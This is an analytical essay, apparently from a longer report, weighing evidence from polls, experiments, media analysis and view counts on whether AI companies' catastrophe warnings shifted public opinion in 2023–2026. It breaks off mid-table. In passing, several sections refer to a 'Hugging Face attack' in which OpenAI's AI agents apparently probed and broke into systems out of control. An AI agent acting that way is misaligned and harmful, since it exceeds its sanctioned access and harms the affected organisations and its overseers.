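A word count gives a sentence in a technical post the same weight as one on national television. The most widely reported audience figures are views on X, mostly for posts by people who had resigned. Although these posts are not lab warnings, they show that audience size depends little on the speaker's rank.

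Of the resignation posts Lichtenberg compared, Jan Leike's drew 6.1 million views and Mrinank Sharma's drew roughly 1 million in its first 48 hours. Jacob Coxon's post, published on 8 September 2026, had more than 115 million views the next day (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026) and over 150 million by the afternoon of 10 September (Forlini, 2026). That was about 150 times as many as Sharma's had at about the same age.

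Leike had jointly led OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, while Coxon was a low-level employee who had spent four months at Anthropic, according to Axios. Neither Coxon's rank nor the money he gave up can explain the first surge of attention to his post. It had already spread by 9 September, when he told Axios that he had left two months before his shares would have vested. Support from inside the company may have helped the post spread. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent.

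Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's posts had "reached more than 100 million people overnight", which treats each view as a person. X counts a view every time a logged-in user sees a post, even if they have seen it before. To illustrate with invented figures, if the average user saw Coxon's post three times and 40 percent of those users were American adults, 150 million views would represent only 20 million American adults, or about one in thirteen.

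Some of those 20 million views will have come from people who scrolled past the post or thought it absurd, and people who shared it to mock it will have added to the total. The count also leaves out people who heard about Coxon on the radio or from a colleague. Polls that ask people whether they followed the calls for a slowdown measure exposure more directly.

View counts are an even worse guide to what elites have heard, because a Senate hearing may have few viewers but some of them are legislators. Axios's reporters said that Amodei and others had been giving them similar warnings for years. Journalists who cover AI had therefore heard many such warnings long before September, so their reaction to Coxon doesn't show how people respond when they first hear the idea.

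A proper comparison between speakers would also need audience figures for Amodei's essays and broadcasts. He called for a slowdown in an interview on CBS's *Sunday Morning* that September (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026), and many Sunday morning television viewers never use X. The interview also came within days of Coxon's post, so either man could have caused the worry of a viewer who was concerned by the following Monday.

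### What survives the trip through the news

Amodei complained about gloomy clips in a reply to the investor Gavin Baker. Baker had argued that Amodei's warnings were feeding a US backlash, especially against data centers, and had urged him to speak more positively about his industry. Amodei answered that his messaging was "about equally balanced between risks and benefits" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings*, 2026).

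The Financial Times count doesn't test that claim, because it had no matching list of words for cures, growth or abundance. One could test it by classifying the passages in his full interviews and then doing the same for the most-watched clips from them. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people talk about AI, describes earlier research that sorted AI news into four narratives:

- existential risk;
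- effective accelerationism, which favours building AI as fast as possible;
- immediate harms to society;
- a balance of risks.

An essay by Amodei might be classified under balance, while a twenty-second clip of him discussing it might be classified under existential risk. If that happened much more often than the reverse, it would support his point.

Coverage of his reply partly supports him. Ma reported the complaint, then noted that Amodei had "famously predicted" that AI could wipe out half of white-collar jobs, though Ma added that Amodei had since toned this down. CBS's headline featured his accusation that the industry had lied about the risks. But these were Amodei's own words, and because he writes essays to jolt people awake, he can expect editors to pick his alarming sentences.

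American editors also seem to prefer caution on most subjects. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), a content analysis of AI news worldwide, found that North American coverage put unusual emphasis on cautionary values.

The difference shrank substantially once the analysis adjusted for the articles' tone, and North American news was also more negative in articles not mainly about AI. Americans would probably have read plenty of cautionary stories about AI even if the companies had stayed quiet. The adjustment may go too far, though, because an article that reports a warning will usually sound negative as a result.

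Worry about losing control of AI also appeared in the press before the companies' campaign began. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied 30 years of New York Times coverage, ending before Anthropic existed, and found growing concern about loss of control alongside hope for advances in fields such as healthcare. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) cites several studies that found the volume of AI news has also risen steeply. A researcher who finds more warnings in newspapers each year should therefore check whether they also make up a larger share of AI coverage.

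The choice of outlets also matters. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) drew on 7,983 American articles, and the three outlets that supplied the most were Forbes, Fortune and Business Insider. Their readers include many investors and managers, so this kind of sample is better evidence of what elites could have read than of what most voters did read. In the British part of the sample, the Guardian supplied 803 of 2,114 articles, so a change in that newspaper's coverage could look like a change in British coverage as a whole.

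The tone and volume of coverage don't show how much of its caution journalists took from the companies. To find out, researchers would have to count the executives, academics, officials and former employees quoted in articles about catastrophic risk. They would also have to record whether the reporter mentioned what each speaker stood to gain, since readers can't discount a warning for self-interest they don't know about.

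### Whether people looked it up

If the warnings had held people's interest, some people would presumably have searched for more information. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that few did. They were studying how to mobilize the public on AI policy and concluded that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction.

Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" grew between August 2021 and September 2025, according to Google Trends, but unevenly and from a very low base. They peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. An international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England that November had little effect on these searches. A smaller peak in August 2025 coincided with a much larger surge in searches for "AI suicide", after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a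 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI regulation" had stayed near zero until that month.

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Yet in various polls about 60 percent of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, and that share had held steady. People may have heard the warnings and put them aside, or they may simply agree that something is worrying when a pollster mentions it.

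Trippenbach and colleagues offered psychological explanations: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledged having no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect how people respond to AI warnings. They argued that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, roused the public because its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many people still remembered bombed cities from the Second World War.

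The search data are weaker evidence than they appear. Google Trends scales its results to the highest point on the chart, so a surge in one term flattens the others, and a line near zero can still represent many searches. Someone alarmed by Amodei might also search for his name or ask ChatGPT instead of searching for the charted terms. Trippenbach and colleagues called search data limited, volatile and easily disturbed by news. The data also can't isolate the companies' influence, because the statement behind the 2023 peak did not come from them alone.

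A post about extinction drew more than 150 million views in two days, which is hard to reconcile with Trippenbach and colleagues' claim that the public turns away from the subject. But they allowed that a bold message could briefly catch people's attention. They doubted that the attention would last or lead to action, and two days of view counts can't show whether they were right. A better test would extend the same searches through 2026 and check whether interest in "AI regulation" stayed high in the weeks after Coxon's post and Amodei's essays.

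The order of events gives their broader view some support. Trippenbach and colleagues recommended starting with harms that people can feel and building from there towards catastrophic risk. Lichtenberg dates the turn in American opinion against data centers to February and March 2026. Sharma posted a warning that February, and Coxon posted one seven months later, when many people were already angry about electricity bills. But the Hugging Face attack also happened between the two posts, and it gave a real example of AI agents out of control, which earlier warnings had lacked. The anger about bills, the attack and three years of warnings from the companies could each have prepared the audience for Coxon.

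## Experiments and message tests on who delivers the warning

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closest to directly testing whether people believe AI executives' warnings. It describes two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which passages they like.

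The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risk because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had never heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious reported "a sizable persuasive effect" and wrote that the script's discussion of future dangers no longer came across as fearmongering.

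This is weak evidence that incidents persuade people whom executives cannot. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the scripts, and the July and August groups met in different weeks, with AI news coming out in between. It published no dial scores or number of participants, so readers cannot tell how large the effect was. It also did not say who commissioned the work. Its summary favours regulation, contrasting a "pro-safety" script with an "opposition" one and recommending a narrative for building support for guardrails.

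The script also changed in other ways. The August version included an acknowledgment that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants began mentioning *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Engagious also replaced a poorly received argument that AI makes people dumber with a more popular one that AI is dehumanizing. Listeners who already liked the script may have found the passage on catastrophe easier to accept.

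Even if the Hugging Face story caused the difference, distrust of the executives may not be the reason. The July argument relied on three men's judgement, while the August one described an event people could picture. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, which tested stories first drafted with ChatGPT in 2023, suggested that vivid stories raise concern, particularly when they show the risk through individual people. The break-in was also new to most participants, whereas many had probably heard that Musk and Altman worry about AI. Much of what the public knew about the break-in came from OpenAI, so although Engagious had removed Altman from the script, the script still relied on his company's information.

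Controlled experiments show that concrete examples of misuse can change opinions. In two of the studies in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who learned about deceptive uses of AI in elections were more likely than a control group to support a complete stop to AI development and use. Even without that information, 39 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats in one control group favoured a ban.

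The July groups also supported six policies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Engagious lists government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies among them. Someone may therefore want AI companies regulated without believing Amodei's warnings, so a poll showing support for regulation is poor evidence of a credibility effect.

### Varying the message

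Most randomized experiments on AI risk have varied the message rather than the speaker. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, highlighted its present effects on society, or emphasized its benefits.

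The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms, such as biased AI systems. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. This counts against the argument that talk of extinction distracts people from the damage AI already does, at least as far as their own worries go. A legislature with time for only one AI bill could still have to choose between the two. Hoes, quoted by the University of Zurich, concluded only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

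Many people see only headlines about Amodei's essays, so the experiments resemble ordinary exposure fairly well. They make it plausible that a warning from an AI lab can have a credibility effect, but they don't show whether a headline naming Anthropic would worry readers more or less than one naming a university.

The tone of a warning also affects how people respond. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports an experiment that randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about AI risk, which were fearful, hopeful or mixed. The fearful article raised perceived risk the most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. The hopeful article raised support for regulation the most, partly because it made people think regulation would work.

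Amodei's essays mix alarm with reassurance. If readers respond to them as they did to these articles, the reassurance should reduce the essays' effect on fear and increase their effect on support for rules. It might also weaken support for a pause, which would look like normalization but could mean that readers were less afraid.

Fear of extinction also seems to be a poor motive for political action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a preregistered trial that Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about various harms from AI. On an index of their willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

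These scores compare the harms with one another. They are not percentages of people, since environmental harm is very unlikely to have moved everyone. A low score also doesn't mean that participants thought extinction was impossible. Someone might fully believe Amodei's warning but doubt that a petition would help. In its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab had planned to compare harms such as job losses, surveillance and existential risk, but not speakers.

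### Scientists, journalists and unnamed speakers

The best controlled evidence on the messenger comes from a study of AI and the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned a representative sample of 2,142 Americans to a control group, which read nothing, or to one of four short texts. The texts described either environmental benefits of AI, such as more efficient buildings, or harms, such as the electricity used in training. Each text came from either a scientist or a journalist.

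Participants then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The control group averaged 8.5. Good news raised the rating by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and 20.7 when it came from a journalist. Bad news lowered it by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and 30.4 when it came from a journalist. Whether the news was good or bad affected ratings far more than who had supposedly written it.

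Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes but found a significant difference between the scientist and the journalist on only one, the appeal of AI-enabled fridges. Chance alone could easily produce one such result. But that difference was 9 points on a 200-point scale and only just significant, so the study could have missed differences of up to about 8 points on the same question. The messenger may also have a small effect on support for environmental regulation of AI companies. Bad news raised that support by 5.4 points overall and by 7.6 when a scientist delivered it. If the two groups were about the same size, it rose by only about 3 when a journalist did.

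Neither messenger resembles Amodei, however, because a scientist and a journalist have no obvious stake in what people think about AI and electricity. The journalist was also reporting scientists' findings, so both texts relied on the same authority. An earlier study of home heating by Hafner and colleagues, which Brodeur and colleagues cite, is more relevant because it varied how knowledgeable and trustworthy the messenger was. It also found that the framing of the message mattered but the messenger did not. People may pay less attention to the speaker than theories of discounting imply, at least when nobody points out what the speaker has to gain.

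The study also offers some evidence on whether warnings hurt AI companies' business, and so whether they are really statements against interest. Bad news lowered people's stated intention to use AI by 9.3 points on average, but it had no significant effect on their willingness to pay for a premium chatbot subscription. A company might therefore put off some casual users without losing much revenue. This inference is tentative because the texts were about energy and people often misjudge what they will buy.

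The same texts lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for humanity by 10.5 points, although they discussed only its environmental harms. So if general worry about AI rises around the time Amodei publishes a new essay, the rise may still have started with concern about electricity bills.

In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) instead hid the speakers' names. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal attempts to block state AI laws. Sixty percent of voters agreed with Pope Leo XIV's statement that the builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment, and 44 percent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley's statement that AI works against the working man. Thirty-eight percent agreed with Altman's prediction of enormous gains from faster science. Thirty-two percent agreed with the investor Marc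 Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31 percent disagreed.

Participants didn't know who was speaking, so these figures measure only the appeal of the words. Toscano and Stone could have measured the effect of each name by showing half the sample the same quotations with names attached. But Altman's quotation was a promise rather than a warning, so even that test wouldn't have measured the effect of his warnings.

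One participant wrote in the comments that "AI was a mistake, and the creators of it have said so themselves." The participant treats the makers' own doubts as proof, which is how a statement against interest should work. But this is one comment, and the participant may have been thinking of Geoffrey Hinton rather than anyone still running a company.

### AI experts and a Harvard audience

Experts can judge a warning on its content more easily than most people can, so the speaker's motives may matter less to them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academic researchers. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, including "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They then read a randomly assigned text and rated the statements again.

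The texts came from very different authors:

- Stuart Russell, a leading academic who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, on the difficulty of keeping AI under control;
- Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, on the dangers of several new technologies;
- Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, on a dramatic near future;
- a *Wired* journalist, on a way to block malicious uses of AI, with no mention of existential risk.

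The experts became slightly more concerned after reading, but Field could not distinguish the change from chance. Aschenbrenner's scenario and the *Wired* article produced similar responses.

This result leaves open whether experts can be persuaded. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so Field could have detected only a large shift. About 90 percent of the 1,090 people he emailed never took part. Of those who did, 77 percent already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many could not have moved much further toward that view. The texts also differed in argument and style, so even a clear difference in their effects could not have been attributed to who wrote them.

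Field printed four of the experts' objections to what they had read, and none concerned the author's motives. One expert complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and two rejected predictions that simply extended a trend line. If this is typical, a company would persuade researchers better by publishing data than by proving its sincerity. Four selected comments are weak evidence, though, and none of the authors they had read was running an AI company.

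A public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026 produced a clearer change. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, which argues that superhuman AI threatens extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions. The event lasted about an hour.

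*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed an anonymous survey both before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median answer moved from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band, but 61 percent of people chose the same band both times.

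| How much people had heard before | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The event had no control group. Some people may have changed their answers because they were seeing the questions a second time or wanted to agree with the speaker. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before the talk, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters who saw the same wording in a 2023 poll. Soares was also helping to study the effect of his own talk.

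Newcomers changed their views most, which fits Field's finding that experts barely changed theirs. But Kestin and Soares asked people only after the event how much they had known beforehand, so someone whom Soares had impressed might have decided that she had known little until then. The apparent reversal among experts is due to two people out of ten.

Soares had a book to sell, but he does not build the systems he warns about, so his talk tests a warning from someone whose conduct matches his words. Amodei might persuade the same audience less because he keeps building such systems, or more because he has seen models that Soares has not.

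### When conduct contradicts the warning

No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 randomly attributed the same AI warning to a company executive and to a scientist, former employee or official. The closest analogue is a climate study by Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber (2016), *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice*. Its online surveys asked people how they would respond to a climate researcher who advised them to save energy, and varied what they learned about the researcher's own energy use. Participants found a researcher with a large carbon footprint less credible and were less inclined to follow the advice.

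Amodei faces the same complaint, that he does not act as though he believes his own warnings. If people respond to him as they did to the climate researcher, reminding them that Anthropic is training its next model should make them find his warnings less convincing.

The comparison is weaker on what each speaker asks for. The climate researcher asked other people to make a sacrifice he had not made himself, whereas Amodei asks governments to restrict his own company along with its rivals. An oil executive who calls for a carbon tax while continuing to drill would be a closer match. Some listeners would think him brave for proposing a tax he would have to pay, while others would suspect that the tax would hurt his competitors more.

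Anthropic also learns about AI by building it, whereas a climate researcher learns nothing about the climate by flying to conferences. Anthropic's staff see how a new model behaves before anyone outside the company does, so continued building could make people both doubt the company's motives and respect its knowledge. The climate surveys can't show which reaction would be stronger.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025 and found that they trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* attributes the gap mainly to a widespread belief that AI research has dangerous unintended consequences. Lab warnings encourage that belief, so they may reduce trust in the companies that issue them.

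Attari and her colleagues measured willingness to follow energy advice, which is different from belief in a danger. A person can ignore energy advice from a frequent flyer and still accept that the climate is warming. Similarly, someone might reject Amodei's proposals because his company keeps building AI, without becoming less worried about the dangers his essay describes.

### Repetition, fading and elites

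Field measured opinions directly after people had read a text, and Kestin and Soares did so at the end of an evening, so their results can't show how long the changes lasted. An immediate test will understate the lasting effect of Amodei's warnings if distrust of the speaker fades before the alarm does, and overstate it if the alarm fades first. Researchers would have to question the same people again weeks later to find out.

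Experiments also usually add a single message to everything participants have already heard. An American in a control group in 2026 may have seen dozens of warnings from AI companies, so comparing her with someone who has just read one more measures only the effect of that last warning. That effect could be close to zero even if earlier warnings had changed both people's minds. Normalization is especially hard to detect this way if it comes from familiarity, which may take months of warnings to build.

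Participants in an experiment read the warning that researchers give them. Outside the experiment, people who think AI companies are lying can skip the warning, and people who already fear AI can seek it out. The effect measured in an experiment may therefore be larger than the effect on the public, or may occur in people who would never otherwise see the warning.

AI researchers are the only elite group that these studies examined separately. Lawmakers, officials and investors encounter warnings in different circumstances from survey participants. A senator can question Amodei in person, ask her staff to check his claims, and hear from his critics and her constituents before she votes. She also has to defend her conclusion in public. Average survey effects are a poor guide to how much her response matters, because a warning that did not change the views of a thousand participants could still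 lead to a change in the law if the chair of the right committee found it persuasive.

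## Opinion polls before and after major warnings

Many Americans feared that AI could end humanity before the heads of AI companies began warning the public about it. On 3 April 2023, six weeks before Altman's Senate testimony, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would wipe out the human race. Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned, for a total of 46 percent. ChatGPT had been out for four months, and the open letter calling for a six-month pause had appeared in March. OpenAI probably contributed to this worry by releasing ChatGPT, but warnings from AI labs can have contributed little.

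The British figures are more compatible with an effect. In 2016, 5 percent of Britons named robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction. The share rose by 10 points in 2023, when YouGov (2023) asked again after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction had made headlines. But YouGov's previous readings dated back to February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT, the statement or both could have caused the rise.

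### One question over three years

YouGov repeated its American question within days and again that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives the result for late 2024. YouGov then compared results from March and June 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and asked the question again in spring 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

| When people answered | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
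|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 45% |

Concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and December 2024, more than sampling error can explain. During that period, Altman testified, three company heads signed the extinction statement, and Amodei warned senators about biological weapons. It is hard to reconcile a drop after the most prominent lab warnings with the view that such warnings raised public concern.

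The order of the questions is unlikely to explain the result. In the first poll, people had just read a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have alarmed them. YouGov removed that prompt from the second poll and also let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. The result was again 46 percent. YouGov changed several things at once, so their effects could have cancelled out, but that would be quite a coincidence.

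A more plausible explanation is that ChatGPT and the pause letter frightened people, and the fright wore off as they used chatbots and nothing terrible happened. However, comparisons between users and non-users don't support the idea that using chatbots reduced concern. In April 2023, 63 percent of frequent AI users were concerned, compared with 37 percent of people who never used it. In the 2024 survey, concern was also higher among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, at 49 percent. Age may explain some of this, because adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those over 65.

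The warnings might also have slowed the fall in concern. Without them, it might have dropped to 30 percent. The series can't rule that out because it has no comparison group that heard no warnings. It does count against the simpler claim that the companies' warnings made the country more fearful, because concern in April 2026 was about where it had been three years earlier.

The recovery is also hard to attribute to the companies. Most of it came between March and June 2025, well before Amodei's long essays of 2026. People were turning against AI more generally at the time. The share who expected it to harm society rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025. Fear for their own jobs doesn't seem to have been the reason, since only 31 percent of workers expected AI to reduce jobs in their industry that June, down from 48 percent in August 2024.

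It also takes little worry to answer "somewhat concerned." In April 2023 YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction. AI ranked fifth, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. But 25 percent were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes. Some of the 46 percent who were concerned about AI must be people who say they are concerned about most threats they are asked about.

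Averages can also hide changes within particular groups. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent.

That is roughly what one would expect if lab warnings persuaded liberals but not conservatives, as they did in Engagious's focus groups, or if people were responding to politicians. President Trump has called the warnings a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, and liberals may find a danger more believable because Trump denies it. Knowing the month in which liberals' views began to change would help to separate these explanations.

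### Unease about AI in general

Other pollsters have tracked attitudes to AI without mentioning extinction. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 37 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2021, 38 percent in 2022 and 52 percent in 2023. The share has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since.

The entire rise therefore took place within about a year of ChatGPT's release, and the average did not visibly increase over three more years of warnings. Here too, groups moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026, the share rose from 42 to 55 percent among adults under 30 and fell from 59 to 47 percent among people aged 50 to 64. A warning that reached everyone equally would not obviously cause these opposite shifts.

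Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026, a pattern much like YouGov's. Semafor covered the results in July 2026 in *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, so the rise came before the events of that September.

Worry about AI has risen slightly among registered voters. In December 2025, 63 percent were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. The increase was 13 points among liberals and 13 points among voters under 30. But "worried about AI" could refer to concerns as different as extinction and homework, and the same poll found that voters expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor.

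### September 2026 as an event study

An event study compares a measure just before and just after an event with a known date. September 2026 looks like a good period for one because several prominent warnings came within days of each other and pollsters ran surveys soon afterward.

The London polling company Public First surveyed Americans for Politico, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). YouGov conducted the interviews for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), and Ipsos conducted those reported in the Reuters article *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, carried by The Straits Times. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared at the end of the month.

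| September 2026 | Event or poll |
|---|---|
| 8 | Jacob Coxon announces that he has left Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, soon agrees with him in public. |
| 12 | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*. |
| 13–15 | Public First surveys 2,064 adults for Politico. |
| 16–18 | YouGov surveys 2,051 adults for CBS News. |
| 17–20 | Ipsos surveys 1,277 adults for Reuters. |
| 23 | Amodei and Altman brief the UN Security Council. |
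| 30 | Quinnipiac publishes its poll. |

The polls found high levels of concern. About two-thirds of Politico's respondents saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17 percent who thought it almost certain. Most of CBS's respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But most of these questions were new, and without earlier answers to the same questions, pollsters cannot tell whether concern rose or estimate a warning's effect.

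Reuters and Ipsos had done so. In their September poll, 39 percent of respondents thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August and the highest share since the question began in March. If the August poll also had 1,277 respondents, the 95 percent margin of error on the change is

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 points. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7, and the reported increase could be noise. The formula also assumes a simple random sample. Pollsters weight their answers to match the population, which usually makes the true margin somewhat wider.

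If the true rise were 3 points, two polls of 1,277 people each would show a statistically significant change only about one time in three. With 2,000 people in each, the margin would shrink to about 3 points, but the polls would still miss the rise about half the time. Ipsos would need about 4,100 people per poll to detect it four times out of five. That is practical, since Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 4,446 adults in August 2025 (*US adults fear AI could steal jobs*, in The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows*).

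The comparison still helps rule out a very large shift. If the September warnings had turned a tenth of the country against AI within a month, the two polls would almost certainly have differed by more than 3 points. The polls are weaker evidence about fear of catastrophe, because someone who already thought AI was bad for society could come to fear extinction and still give the same answer.

Quinnipiac also repeated a question from its poll of 30 March and found that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from the earlier result. The Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and three of Amodei's essays all came between the two polls. The result doesn't support the idea that the warnings made people more negative about AI as a whole, though a question about daily life may be a poor way to detect fear of a future disaster.

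A clear majority of registered voters already thought AI was moving too fast before Amodei published his first long essay of the year, *The Adolescence of Technology*, and well before he called for a slowdown. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reported a poll that finished on 26 January, the day the essay came out. About 60 percent of voters thought the use of AI was moving too fast, 30 percent thought the pace about right and 6 percent thought it too slow. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), published on 8 October, reported an AP-NORC poll in which the figures were 64, 27 and 8 percent. AP-NORC asked all adults about the development of AI, not its use, so the 4-point difference between the polls can't measure a change in opinion.

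Even a clear jump in September would have been hard to attribute to one person's statement. None of the polls took place between Coxon's announcement and Amodei's essay, so they can't be used to separate the effect of an employee's resignation from that of a warning by his former chief executive, and only the latter was a lab warning. Other news could also have influenced responses. On 16 September, as YouGov began interviewing for CBS, The Express Tribune reported that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main attack.

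Lack of exposure is a weaker explanation for the small change. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent of respondents said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. Some will have overstated how closely they followed the news, as people do in surveys. But even if the 3-point rise were real and occurred entirely among that 69 percent, it would be a rise of only about 4 points within that group.

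### Why the polls do not form a trend

The table lists 2026 poll questions about extinction in date order, though the order alone may not show the effect of the warnings. The questions come from the YouGov, Politico and Quinnipiac polls, a survey for the magazine The Argument described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), and the October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, which The Pulse of NH covered.

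| Poll in 2026 | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 31 March–2 April | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico, 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
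| ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos, October | High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |

Fear of extinction did not nearly triple over the summer and then more than halve within weeks, as it would seem if these results were read as a trend. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent could truthfully say she is concerned, call the risk moderate, and deny that extinction is likely.

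The results depend as much on which answers are grouped together as on how the question is worded. Politico's 63 percent includes 26 percent who called the risk moderate. Excluding them leaves 37 percent, close to the 33 percent who saw a high risk in October. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, which is easier to agree with than a statement that it will. The Argument also surveyed registered voters rather than all adults.

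Even a small change in the subject of a poll question can produce inconsistent results. In a 2026 survey, YouGov asked about the danger that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41 percent were concerned. AI is a technology, so this share should be at least as large as the 45 percent who were concerned about AI that spring. The 4-point gap may be chance, but YouGov found a similar pattern in 2023, when more people were worried about extinction by nuclear weapons than about extinction from any cause. Naming a particular danger makes it easier to imagine. An AI company's warning also names a danger, so some apparent belief in AI risk may be a reaction to having just heard it mentioned.

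### Interviewing the same people twice

The best measurement of change in 2026 comes from a panel survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The center surveyed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, and 1,241 people took part both times.

Most polls draw a fresh sample each time, so a change in the result may only mean that different people answered. A panel survey questions the same people again, so researchers can subtract each person's earlier answer from their later one. A person's constant dislike of technology, for example, cancels out. The more closely people's two answers agree, the more noise this subtraction removes.

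| View | February–March | June–July | Average change in the same people | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
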